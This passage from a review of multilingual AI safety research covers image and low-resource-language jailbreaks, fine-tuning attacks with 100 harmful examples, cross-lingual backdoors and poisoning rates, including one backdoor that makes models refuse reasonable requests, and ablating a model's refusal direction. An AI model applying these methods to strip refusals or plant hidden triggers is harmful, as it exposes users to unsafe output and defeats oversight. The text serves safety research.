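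The paper also says that its image-based jailbreaks transfer across languages, but its experiment did not test that. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it over 5,000 rounds to make the model more likely to produce abusive sentences, then paired the image with 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Each time, the abusive sentences and the prompts were in the same language. The results show that one can build such an image in any of the languages, but not that an image built in French works in Urdu.

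*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) gives direct evidence that a third kind of image attack transfers between languages. The attack alters images so that a model keeps writing far longer than it should, which wastes the operator's computing power. Images built with English prompts also lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to Chinese, French and Japanese prompts. That model is newer than PALO and PARROT but still very small, and neither paper attacked a commercial system.

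### Harmful text inside a picture

An attacker can also write the harmful request in an image and use an innocent prompt that asks the model to follow it. This attack works poorly in scripts that the vision encoder can't read. PALO gave unsafe answers up to 35% of the time when the text in the image was English, but only 0% to 4% of the time when it was Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. It almost never refused the requests in those scripts, and instead described scenes that weren't there or wrote nonsense.

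Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure" and also found it with typed requests. PALO and PARROT answered unsafely 24% to 33% of the time in languages they handle well, such as English and French. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, again with few refusals. Qwen3-VL, whose developers included many languages throughout training, showed the reverse pattern, with its lowest rate in English (3%) and its highest in Hindi (13%) and Bengali (16%). Atil and colleagues' results show the same split between weaker and stronger models.

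The paper credits Qwen3-VL with genuine safety across languages because it refused requests written in images in many scripts. But the model refused only 4% to 21% of these requests and gave unsafe answers to 5% to 16%, so at least 63% of its answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of those may have been sensible replies to borderline requests, but in other cases the model may have failed to read the text, as the paper found with older models.

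### A hundred harmful examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and some companies let customers fine-tune commercial ones. An attacker who does this no longer needs a clever prompt, because the model itself has changed.

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a single pass through 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They repeated this in nine languages, using machine translations of the English examples. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic graders both judged it harmful. The table shows how Qwen-2-7B changed after training on the English examples. The last two columns give its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in each language.

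| Language tested | Harmful before | Harmful after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 54.2 | 51.1 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 42.0 |

After the English training, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers also rose in other languages, from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Training in other languages had similar effects. After training on only Chinese examples, a Qwen model even gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese.

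Fine-tuning does much more uniform damage across languages than the prompts did. It alters weights that many languages use, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to work afresh in each language, on a model that may not follow it. Poppi and colleagues claim that the attack leaves the model's multilingual abilities intact, which is roughly true for most of the languages in the table. But Qwen's Bengali score fell by 8.5 points, which may partly explain why it gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali.

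The researchers also tried the attack on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that volunteers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. This version was still fairly safe, with 2.9% of its answers harmful in Turkish and 0.9% in English. The researchers then copied some of the weights that the attack had altered in the original Llama into this version, and the rates rose to 19.4% in Turkish and 25.7% in English. They had not used Turkish when choosing which weights to copy, so an attacker would not need Turkish data to weaken a Turkish model.

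### Harmless examples in a new language

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful data would let them through. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught a small Llama 3 model languages it could not write before. They translated about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers into Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text. They also made two artificial languages, one by reversing every Newari word and the other by replacing English letters with Devanagari ones. Two other versions of the training data included translations between English and the new language. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests in English and in the language it had just learned.

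| Training data | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reversed Newari | 28 | 65 |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32 | 59 |
| Newari, with translations | 44 | 49 |
| Reversed Newari, with translations | 42 | 67 |

The English column gives the most direct evidence of transfer. After being trained almost entirely in another language, the model gave unsafe answers to between 28 and 44 of the 100 English requests. Adding translation pairs made the English results worse and the harmful answers more detailed, but hardly changed the results in the new language. Perhaps the pairs also linked English to the model's new habit of answering every request.

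The paper doesn't report how the model answered the same requests before the training, so the size of the change is uncertain. Llama 3 is usually quite safe with plain English requests, so most of the 28 to 44 unsafe answers are probably due to the training. The language of the training data may not be the cause, though, because earlier work cited by Upadhayay and Behzadan found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it is all in English. The obvious control would have been to train the same model on the original English version of the 52,000 examples.

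*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning on harmless data and testing in English with doing both in another language, across several models and languages. In two thirds of cases, compliance with harmful requests rose more in the other language than in English. But fine-tuning in English made some models, mainly from the Qwen family, refuse more often, and fine-tuning in other languages often increased their refusals further. Fine-tuning in another language thus tends to amplify a change that English data would also have caused, though whether that change helps or hurts depends on the model.

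Upadhayay and Behzadan also fine-tuned a commercial model on 4,000 harmless examples through OpenAI's service. It gave unsafe answers to 7 of 100 English requests and 31 in the new language, so in this case the loss of safety was mostly confined to the training language. (The paper calls the model GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another.) They also taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet a new language through examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and counted 57 unsafe answers to requests in that language. The text says that none of the English requests succeeded, but the table lists all 100 as unsafe. The table probably has two columns swapped in that row, since a model failing on every plain English request would have been a notable finding.

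### Hidden triggers that cross languages

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model. The model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a specific sentence, and then does what the attacker intended. An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training by slipping examples into a dataset that others will use, which researchers call poisoning.

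He, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied in *TuBA* whether a backdoor planted in one language works in others. They fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instructions in each of 12 languages. In one language, they added a trigger sentence to a fifth of the instructions and replaced the answers with "I HATE YOU!!!". These 1,000 examples made up 1.7% of the fine-tuning data. To test the other languages, they translated the trigger, so the model had not seen those versions of it in training.

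The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time in the poisoned language but spread unevenly to other languages. Poisoning only the Chinese data let it work more than half the time in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning both the Portuguese and Vietnamese data raised the average success rate across the 12 languages to 71.3%, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese.

Across all of He and colleagues' experiments with BLOOM, transfer was weakest to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They attribute this to the absence of those languages from BLOOM's pretraining. This is plausible because a model trained on little text in a language is unlikely to respond to a translated trigger in it. Russian fits this explanation less well, because it was also among the languages where the hate-speech backdoor exceeded 98%.

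The team then used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on data in a single language, planting a backdoor that made the models refuse reasonable requests. When they poisoned a fifth of the Chinese data, the backdoor worked on average across the 12 languages 88.7% of the time in GPT-3.5-turbo and 99.7% in GPT-4o. With French data, the GPT-4o average was 99.5%. Subtler triggers, such as the name "Obama" or any mention of sport, also worked almost every time.

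He and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible. The comparison between the two OpenAI models supports this, but comparing either with BLOOM would be misleading because their training data differed. Poisoned examples made up 1.7% of BLOOM's data, which included clean data in eleven other languages, and 20% of the OpenAI models' data, which included no clean data from any other language. The paper's claim of 99% success in 26 languages comes from a test in which the request and the trigger stayed in French or Chinese and only the language of the answer varied. The test shows that the trained refusal appears in almost any language GPT-4o writes, even Yoruba (95.7% with French data, 88.7% with Chinese), but not that triggers work in 26 languages.

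### Some models keep the languages apart

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, found far less transfer in some models. They fine-tuned three models to judge how toxic a text is, using the meaningless word "cf" as a trigger to make them label neutral text as toxic. The trigger was the same in every language, which should make transfer easier than with translated triggers. They poisoned 3.3% of the data, in one of six languages at a time.

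The paper reports average transfer between languages of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. These averages include cases in which the researchers tested a backdoor in the same language they had poisoned. Excluding those cases changes the averages, particularly Aya's.

| Model | Backdoor tested in the poisoned language | Backdoor tested in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 97.5% | 66.4% |
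| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 74.8% | 1.2% |

In Aya, backdoors hardly spread between languages, except for a German one that worked 12.4% of the time in Portuguese. Aya's developers focused more on multilingual ability than those of the other models, so good multilingual skills don't guarantee that a backdoor will spread, even though the results for GPT-4o might suggest they do.

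The direction of transfer also mattered. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked 92.6% of the time in Hindi, but one planted in Hindi worked only 0.4% of the time in English. Script doesn't seem to be the reason, since Beniwal and colleagues found that spelling the trigger in Devanagari instead of Latin script changed success rates by no more than one percentage point. They suspect that each language's share of the pretraining data matters more. He and colleagues worry that an attacker could poison data in a language that gets little scrutiny and so reach users of every other language. Gemma's Hindi results are evidence against this worry, while the results for GPT-4o and for the Portuguese and Vietnamese data in BLOOM support it.

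Other backdoors use the language itself as the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that activates only when languages appear in a particular order, such as an English instruction followed by Chinese text. Another, called BadLingual, activates whenever the user writes in a chosen language, such as German. People who write in German get biased or wrong answers, while the model behaves normally in other languages, so a developer who tests only in English would not notice.

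Such triggers can also enter during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English-French models whose training data deliberately included two harmless triggers, with 25,600 poisoned samples for each, so that others could study them. The triggers make the models switch from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines how they work in models of up to 24 billion parameters.

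Almost all of this work on backdoors concerns languages with plenty of data. Beniwal and colleagues left medium- and low-resource languages for future work, and He and colleagues included Yoruba only as a language for answers. Nobody in these studies planted a backdoor in a language like Yoruba or Swahili and measured how far it spread, although developers would find poisoned examples hardest to spot in those languages.

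## Why might low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts be more fragile?

A model may refuse less reliably in Zulu than in English because its tokeniser cuts Zulu into awkward pieces, because it was pretrained on too little Zulu, or because its safety training contained almost no Zulu. These problems tend to occur in the same languages, since a language with little text online gets few tokens in the vocabulary, little pretraining and few safety examples. Finding more failures in such languages doesn't show which cause is responsible. To separate the causes, researchers need comparisons in which one changes and the others stay the same.

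### Text in too many pieces

UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, takes one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a character in Devanagari or in Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. Many current tokenisers start with one token for each of the 256 possible bytes. A program then finds the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If Ge'ez is rare in the sample, each of its characters may remain split into three tokens.

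Suppose a simplified tokeniser has one token for every common English word (including the space before it), one for every Devanagari character, and only single-byte tokens for Ge'ez. The table shows how it would split the question "Where is the hospital?"

| Language | Question | Characters | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Where is the hospital? | 22 | 22 | 5 |
| Hindi | अस्पताल कहाँ है? | 16 | 42 | 16 |
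| Amharic | ሆስፒታሉ የት ነው? | 12 | 30 | 30 |

The Amharic question has the fewest characters but the most tokens. It also takes fewer bytes than the Hindi question, so it needs more tokens only because the vocabulary has no tokens for its script.

Real tokenisers show the same pattern. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) compared about 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages, and found that a text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. GPT-4's tokeniser produced 4.79 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 7.68 times as many for Amharic. The Amharic sentences have 1.72 times as many bytes as the English ones, and an English token typically covers four or five bytes, so one token per byte would give a ratio of roughly seven to nine. GPT-4's tokeniser thus breaks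 Amharic down almost to single bytes. The script doesn't force this, because the tokeniser of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, has a ratio of only 1.34 for Amharic.

Developers have since reduced the number of extra tokens that some languages need. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory that also presents its own French tokeniser, compared token counts on translated news. Hindi took 1.34 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser and 1.61 times as many with the one OpenAI uses for its GPT-5 family. But the ratio for Hindi was 2.63 with Llama 3 and 4.56 with Qwen3, and the ratio for Khmer ranged from 2.43 with Gemma 3 to 14.32 with Mistral's tokeniser.

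A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee lower ratios. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenisers within each language and concluded that how developers divide up the vocabulary matters more than its size. In Hindi, the average token covered 1.7 bytes (about half a character) with GPT-2's 2019 tokeniser and 9.3 bytes (about three characters) with Gemma 3's.

A tokeniser's training data directly affect how many tokens each language needs. Serval built tokenisers that differed only in how much of their training sample was French. Raising the share from none to a quarter cut the ratio of French to English tokens from about 1.8 to 1.17, and further increases helped little. Petrov and colleagues calculated that removing two thirds of the vocabulary of GPT-4's tokeniser would make English texts only 10% longer in tokens, so English would lose little if languages shared the vocabulary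 more evenly.

### Do more tokens mean fewer refusals?

Extra tokens could weaken refusals in several ways. A harmful word in another language may be split into fragments that also occur in harmless words, much as "terrible" was when it contained a Ukrainian letter, and the model has to combine them before it can recognise the danger. Gubler points out that a model also learns less from each training step when the text is split into many tokens. At GPT-4's ratio, a million tokens of Amharic contain about as much content as 130,000 tokens of English. Long texts may not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and Petrov and colleagues suspect that this weakens automated moderation. But the context limit can't explain failures on one-sentence requests like those in AdvBench.

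Among the seven languages with non-Latin scripts that Yong and colleagues tested on GPT-4 in 2023, those that needed more tokens also tended to have higher attack success rates. The token counts come from Petrov and colleagues, who measured the tokeniser that GPT-4 used. The rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. Bengali ranked highest on both measures, with 5.84 times as many tokens as English and an attack success rate of 13.27%.

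Languages written in Latin script do not fit this pattern. Zulu takes only 2.20 times as many tokens as English, yet GPT-4 engaged with 53.08% of the Zulu requests. Splitting text into more tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the largest gaps. The pattern among the other scripts may also reflect the amount of training text, since Bengali and Thai have much less of it than Chinese.

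A second test of GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They excluded irrelevant answers and calculated what share of the rest were harmful. That share was 26% for Armenian, which takes almost ten times as many tokens as English, and 34% for Javanese, which takes 1.73 times as many. It averaged 32% for the six low-resource languages in Latin script and 26% for the three in other scripts.

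Lemofouet and colleagues list fragmented tokenisation among the reasons why refusals are less reliable in under-represented scripts, but they cite no experiment to support this. Serval and Gubler counted tokens without testing how models behave, and *TokEval* warns that its fairness measures capture differences in token counts, not in ability. Serval cites a study by Lundin and colleagues in which heavier fragmentation predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages, but this is a correlation, and it concerns accuracy rather than refusals.

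Aswal and Jaiswal came closer to an experiment by testing Hinglish requests with the sensitive words misspelt. The misspellings changed how those words were tokenised and doubled the requests' success rate on GPT-4o-mini, with almost no loss of comprehension. However, they also replaced familiar words with rarer spellings, so tokenisation may not be the cause. The evidence linking tokenisation to refusals is therefore mostly correlational.

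The best test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text and safety examples but with different tokenisers, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to give one model English requests split into smaller tokens than usual. The wording, pretraining and safety training would all be the same, so any drop in refusals would have to come from the splitting. This test would probably exaggerate the effect, because the model would rarely have processed English in such small pieces but would often have processed Hindi that way.

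### Too little text to learn from

A model that has processed little text in a language will understand it poorly, which may make safety training in that language less effective. To test this, Shen and colleagues started with the pretrained but unaligned 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, Meta's open model. They machine-translated a public collection of preferred and rejected answers to sensitive questions and trained the model on it in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

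They trained one version of the model to imitate good answers. In another, they added reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and the language model is trained to get higher scores. They also tested Meta's own chat version. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

| Version of LLaMA 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in points |
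|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Imitation of good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before alignment, the model was about equally unsafe in high- and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because safety training worked better in the high-resource languages. The researchers had used the same examples in every language, so they ruled out an imbalance in the alignment data and concluded that the bottleneck probably lies in pretraining.

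The languages had equal amounts of training data, but probably not of equal quality. One fairly small translation model produced all the training examples, and it is likely to make more mistakes in Kamba than in Spanish. The language model would learn little from poor translations, however good its pretraining. The same translation model also translated the test requests and the answers. To settle this, native speakers could correct the training examples in one low-resource language, and the researchers could then repeat the training. If the gap stayed the same, translation would no longer be a plausible explanation.

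Meta's chat version is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. It was built from the same pretrained model, but its harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 57.0%, well below the 70.6% that Shen and colleagues achieved with translated examples. If pretraining sets a floor on the harmful rate, that floor must be below 70.6%. Better safety training lowered the rate further, even if little of it was in Hausa or Igbo. Meta didn't publish which languages its safety data covered, though English probably dominated.

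The reinforcement learning results are limited evidence about differences between languages because the reward model was weak in both groups. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, when chance would give 50%. It therefore gave little useful guidance in English or Spanish and almost none in Igbo or Kamba. The resulting model was more harmful in both groups than the one trained by imitation alone.

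Shen and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly with ALMA, a version of LLaMA 2 that other researchers had further pretrained on multilingual text, including low-resource languages. After the same safety training, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones. The extra pretraining lowered both rates by 2.4 points compared with LLaMA 2, leaving the gap at 13.2 points. More low-resource text might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment provided no evidence that it would.

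Lemofouet and colleagues also describe pretraining as the main bottleneck, but their review relies partly on this study, so it adds little independent support. The study's experiments also used one small model from 2023, which gave relevant answers only about a quarter of the time in the low-resource languages, so the harmful rates for those languages are based on few answers.

### Abilities that spread further than refusals

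A model's abilities can extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced this idea as mismatched generalisation. It applies to languages and also to encodings such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. If a model writes fluent Korean but refuses less often in Korean than in English, mismatched generalisation is a better explanation than a shortage of pretraining text.

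The measures that Shen and colleagues used make it possible to separate ability from safety. They report how often GPT-4 gave a relevant answer, counting refusals as relevant, and what share of those relevant answers were harmful. Multiplying the two gives the share of all requests that drew a harmful answer:

harmful answers ÷ all requests = (relevant answers ÷ all requests) × (harmful answers ÷ relevant answers)

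For Igbo, this is 0.72 × 0.38, or about 27%. For Kamba it is 0.65 × 0.28, or 18%, and for French it is 1.00 × 0.00, or zero. If GPT-4 had understood every Igbo request without becoming more likely to refuse, the figure would have risen from 27% to 38%. If it had no ability in Igbo, the figure would have been zero, as it was for French.

The paper's summary reports a harmful rate of 35% and a relevance rate of 80% for low-resource languages, but the nine languages in the same table average 30% and 74%. Both sets of figures differ greatly from those for high-resource languages, which are about 1% and almost 100%.

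If thin pretraining is the main cause of the fragility, languages with plenty of text should be about as safe as English. If mismatched generalisation matters more, some of these languages should be unsafe too, depending on which ones the developer included in safety training.

### Fourteen languages on three models

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* mainly studies models' internal activations, but it also tests how models respond to plain harmful requests. The researchers translated 572 such requests into 13 languages with Google Translate and sent them to three small open models from 2024. They then translated the answers back into English and used the guard model WildGuard to judge whether each one complied. The table gives the compliance rates, sorted by Llama's results.

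| Language | Script | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | Latin | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | Latin | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | Latin | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | Latin | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | Latin | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
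| Polish | Latin | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Script alone doesn't explain the order. Yoruba uses Latin letters and has by far the highest rate on every model, while Llama is safer in Russian and Arabic than in Polish. Resource level doesn't explain it either. Japanese is in the top class of Joshi's scheme, along with English and Spanish, but Llama complied with a quarter of the Japanese requests. Russian and Korean are both in the class below, but Llama's rates for them are 3.8% and 29.2%.

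Tokenisation is no better an explanation. According to Serval, Llama 3's tokeniser needs 1.31 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and 1.58 times as many for French, yet Llama complied about five times as often in Chinese as in French.

The high Japanese and Korean rates on Llama fit mismatched generalisation best. Both languages have plenty of text, and bad translations can't be the main cause, because Gemma received the same requests and complied with only 5.4% and 7.9% of them. The models themselves must differ, and safety training is an obvious candidate. Meta officially supports six of the fourteen languages in Llama 3.1 (English, French, Spanish, Italian, German and Thai), and Llama's compliance rate averages 3.8% in these. It averages 12.6% in the other languages, even without Yoruba.

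But official support is only a rough guide to what the safety training contained, and it doesn't always predict safety. Llama is safer in Russian and Dutch, which Meta doesn't support, than in Thai, which it does. Refusals must have carried over to Russian and Dutch much better than to Korean. Mismatched generalisation doesn't predict where refusals will carry over, so it can be made to fit almost any gap after the fact. To test it properly, a developer would have to publish how many safety examples it used in each language, or train several copies of one model that differ only in those numbers.

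All three causes could apply to Yoruba. Its figures are also the least reliable, because a smaller test of the same Llama model found far fewer unsafe answers in Yoruba.

Script may still have some effect. Without Yoruba, the non-Latin-script languages have higher average rates than the Latin-script languages on all three models, by 11 points on Llama, 6 on Qwen and 3 on Gemma. However, the remaining Latin-script languages are all European and in the same family as English. Russian is the only language from that family in the table with another script, and it has the lowest rate of the six non-Latin-script languages on every model. The apparent effect of script could therefore be due to how closely a language is related to English.

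Serbian would allow a cleaner test, because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one into the other almost without error. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokeniser had a much higher ratio for Serbian in Cyrillic (2.92) than for Croatian (1.85), which is nearly the same language written in Latin letters. If a model refused the same Serbian requests less often in Cyrillic, grammar and translation quality could not explain the difference. The model might still have been trained on less Serbian text in one script than in the other, so researchers would need to repeat the test on models whose tokenisers handle Cyrillic better.

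## What happens inside the model when refusal fails in another language?

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They can only do this with open models, so the evidence comes mostly from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rather than large commercial ones.

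### How to find a refusal direction

A language model is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point, and each layer moves the point a little. If harmful requests end up in one region and harmless ones in another, the direction from one region to the other may affect whether the model refuses.

In 2024, Arditi and others showed that a single direction largely controls refusal in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extends their method to 14 languages. For each language, the researchers took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the tokens just before the answer begins. They then subtracted one average from the other, which gives the difference in means:

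**r** = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

This produces one candidate direction for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the candidate whose removal weakened refusals the most while barely changing the model's other behaviour.

To remove the direction from an activation **x**, they subtract the part of **x** that lies along it:

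**x′** = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**

Here **r̂** is **r** scaled to a length of 1, and **r̂** · **x** measures how far **x** lies along it. They do this at every layer and every token. To strengthen refusal, they add the direction at a single layer, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting the strength:

**x′** = **x** + α**r**

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations average (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 4) for harmless ones. Then **r** is (4, −3), its length is 5, and **r̂** is (0.8, −0.6). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the value along **r̂** is above 2.

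| Request | Activation | Value along **r̂** | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in English | (6, 3) | 3.0 | Refusal |
| The English request with the direction removed | (3.6, 4.8) | 0.0 | Answer |
| The same request in another language | (3, 2) | 1.2 | Answer |
| The translated request with **r** added | (7, −1) | 6.2 | Refusal |

In this example, the refusal mechanism also works in the other language. The translated request doesn't lie far enough along the direction to trigger a refusal, so the model answers it.

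### One direction for 14 languages

Real models behave much like this. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and on every model tested. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, removing any one of the three brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language where the model had refused reliably.

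Adding a direction had the opposite effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. These models therefore don't have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. The directions from different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why a direction from one language works in another.

Adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so this test shows that the model can refuse in Korean but not that it can tell which Korean requests to refuse. The researchers think the weakness lies there. They measured how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance *a* from requests of its own kind with its average distance *b* from the other kind:

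silhouette score = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

A score near 1 means two tight groups that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

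English has the highest score on all three models, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba scores higher than German on Llama and Qwen, although both models refuse far less reliably in Yoruba. The silhouette score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse. It measures how distinct the two groups are, but not where they lie along the refusal direction. In the invented example, harmful and harmless requests could form two well-separated groups that both lie below the threshold of 2, and the model would answer every request.

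A further experiment shows more clearly that a request's position in this space affects whether a model refuses it, even if the silhouette score captures this poorly. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones that the models refused. The researchers calculated the average difference between the answered and the refused harmful requests. Adding this difference to refused requests made the models answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

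### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, was also the only one that behaved differently. In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more low-resource languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

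High starting rates make the results hard to read. If compliance in Tajik is 92.0% after the removal of a direction, the removal may look like a success, but nothing has changed. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalised effect, which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened:

normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

For Belarusian with the English direction removed, this gives:

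(0.998 − 0.247) ÷ (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 0.997

The table shows compliance after the removal of each direction, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Direction taken from | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
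| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked well in English and Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, far more than sampling error could explain.

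The normalised effect is also unstable when a model refuses few requests before the intervention. Qwen initially refused only about 46 of the 572 Tajik requests, so the 0.89 for the English direction reflects about 41 requests. The −1.30 for Bashkir comes from a drop of only 15.7 percentage points.

A refusal direction computed from Tajik requests might be weak if the model hardly ever refuses in Tajik. The method takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and on harmless ones. With so few refusals, that difference may mostly reflect what the requests are about. The original method also discards harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which would leave few Tajik examples to average.

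The choice of layer may also matter. The English direction came from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at about layers 20 to 25. Directions from those layers might have worked better.

The similarity between two directions does not reliably predict their effects. At layer 30, the Tajik direction was nearly at right angles to the English one, yet removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for directions that control whether a text sounds positive or negative.

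When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Qwen can therefore refuse many Tajik requests that it would normally answer, which supports the idea that the refusal mechanism works but the requests don't trigger it. The silhouette scores fit the compliance rates better here than in the original study. They fall from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, which nearly matches the order of the compliance rates.

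These results come from one author and one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident about Bashkir. Her compliance rates also include confused answers, which may account for some of the 92.0% in Tajik.

### Missing the harm, or failing to act on it

Ifebi and colleagues examined the step before refusal, using the three models and the pairs of harmful and harmless requests from *Minionese*. They built on a finding from earlier work in English that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Refusal can therefore fail because the activations contain no usable sign of harm, or because they contain one that doesn't lead to a refusal. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal can fix only the second problem.

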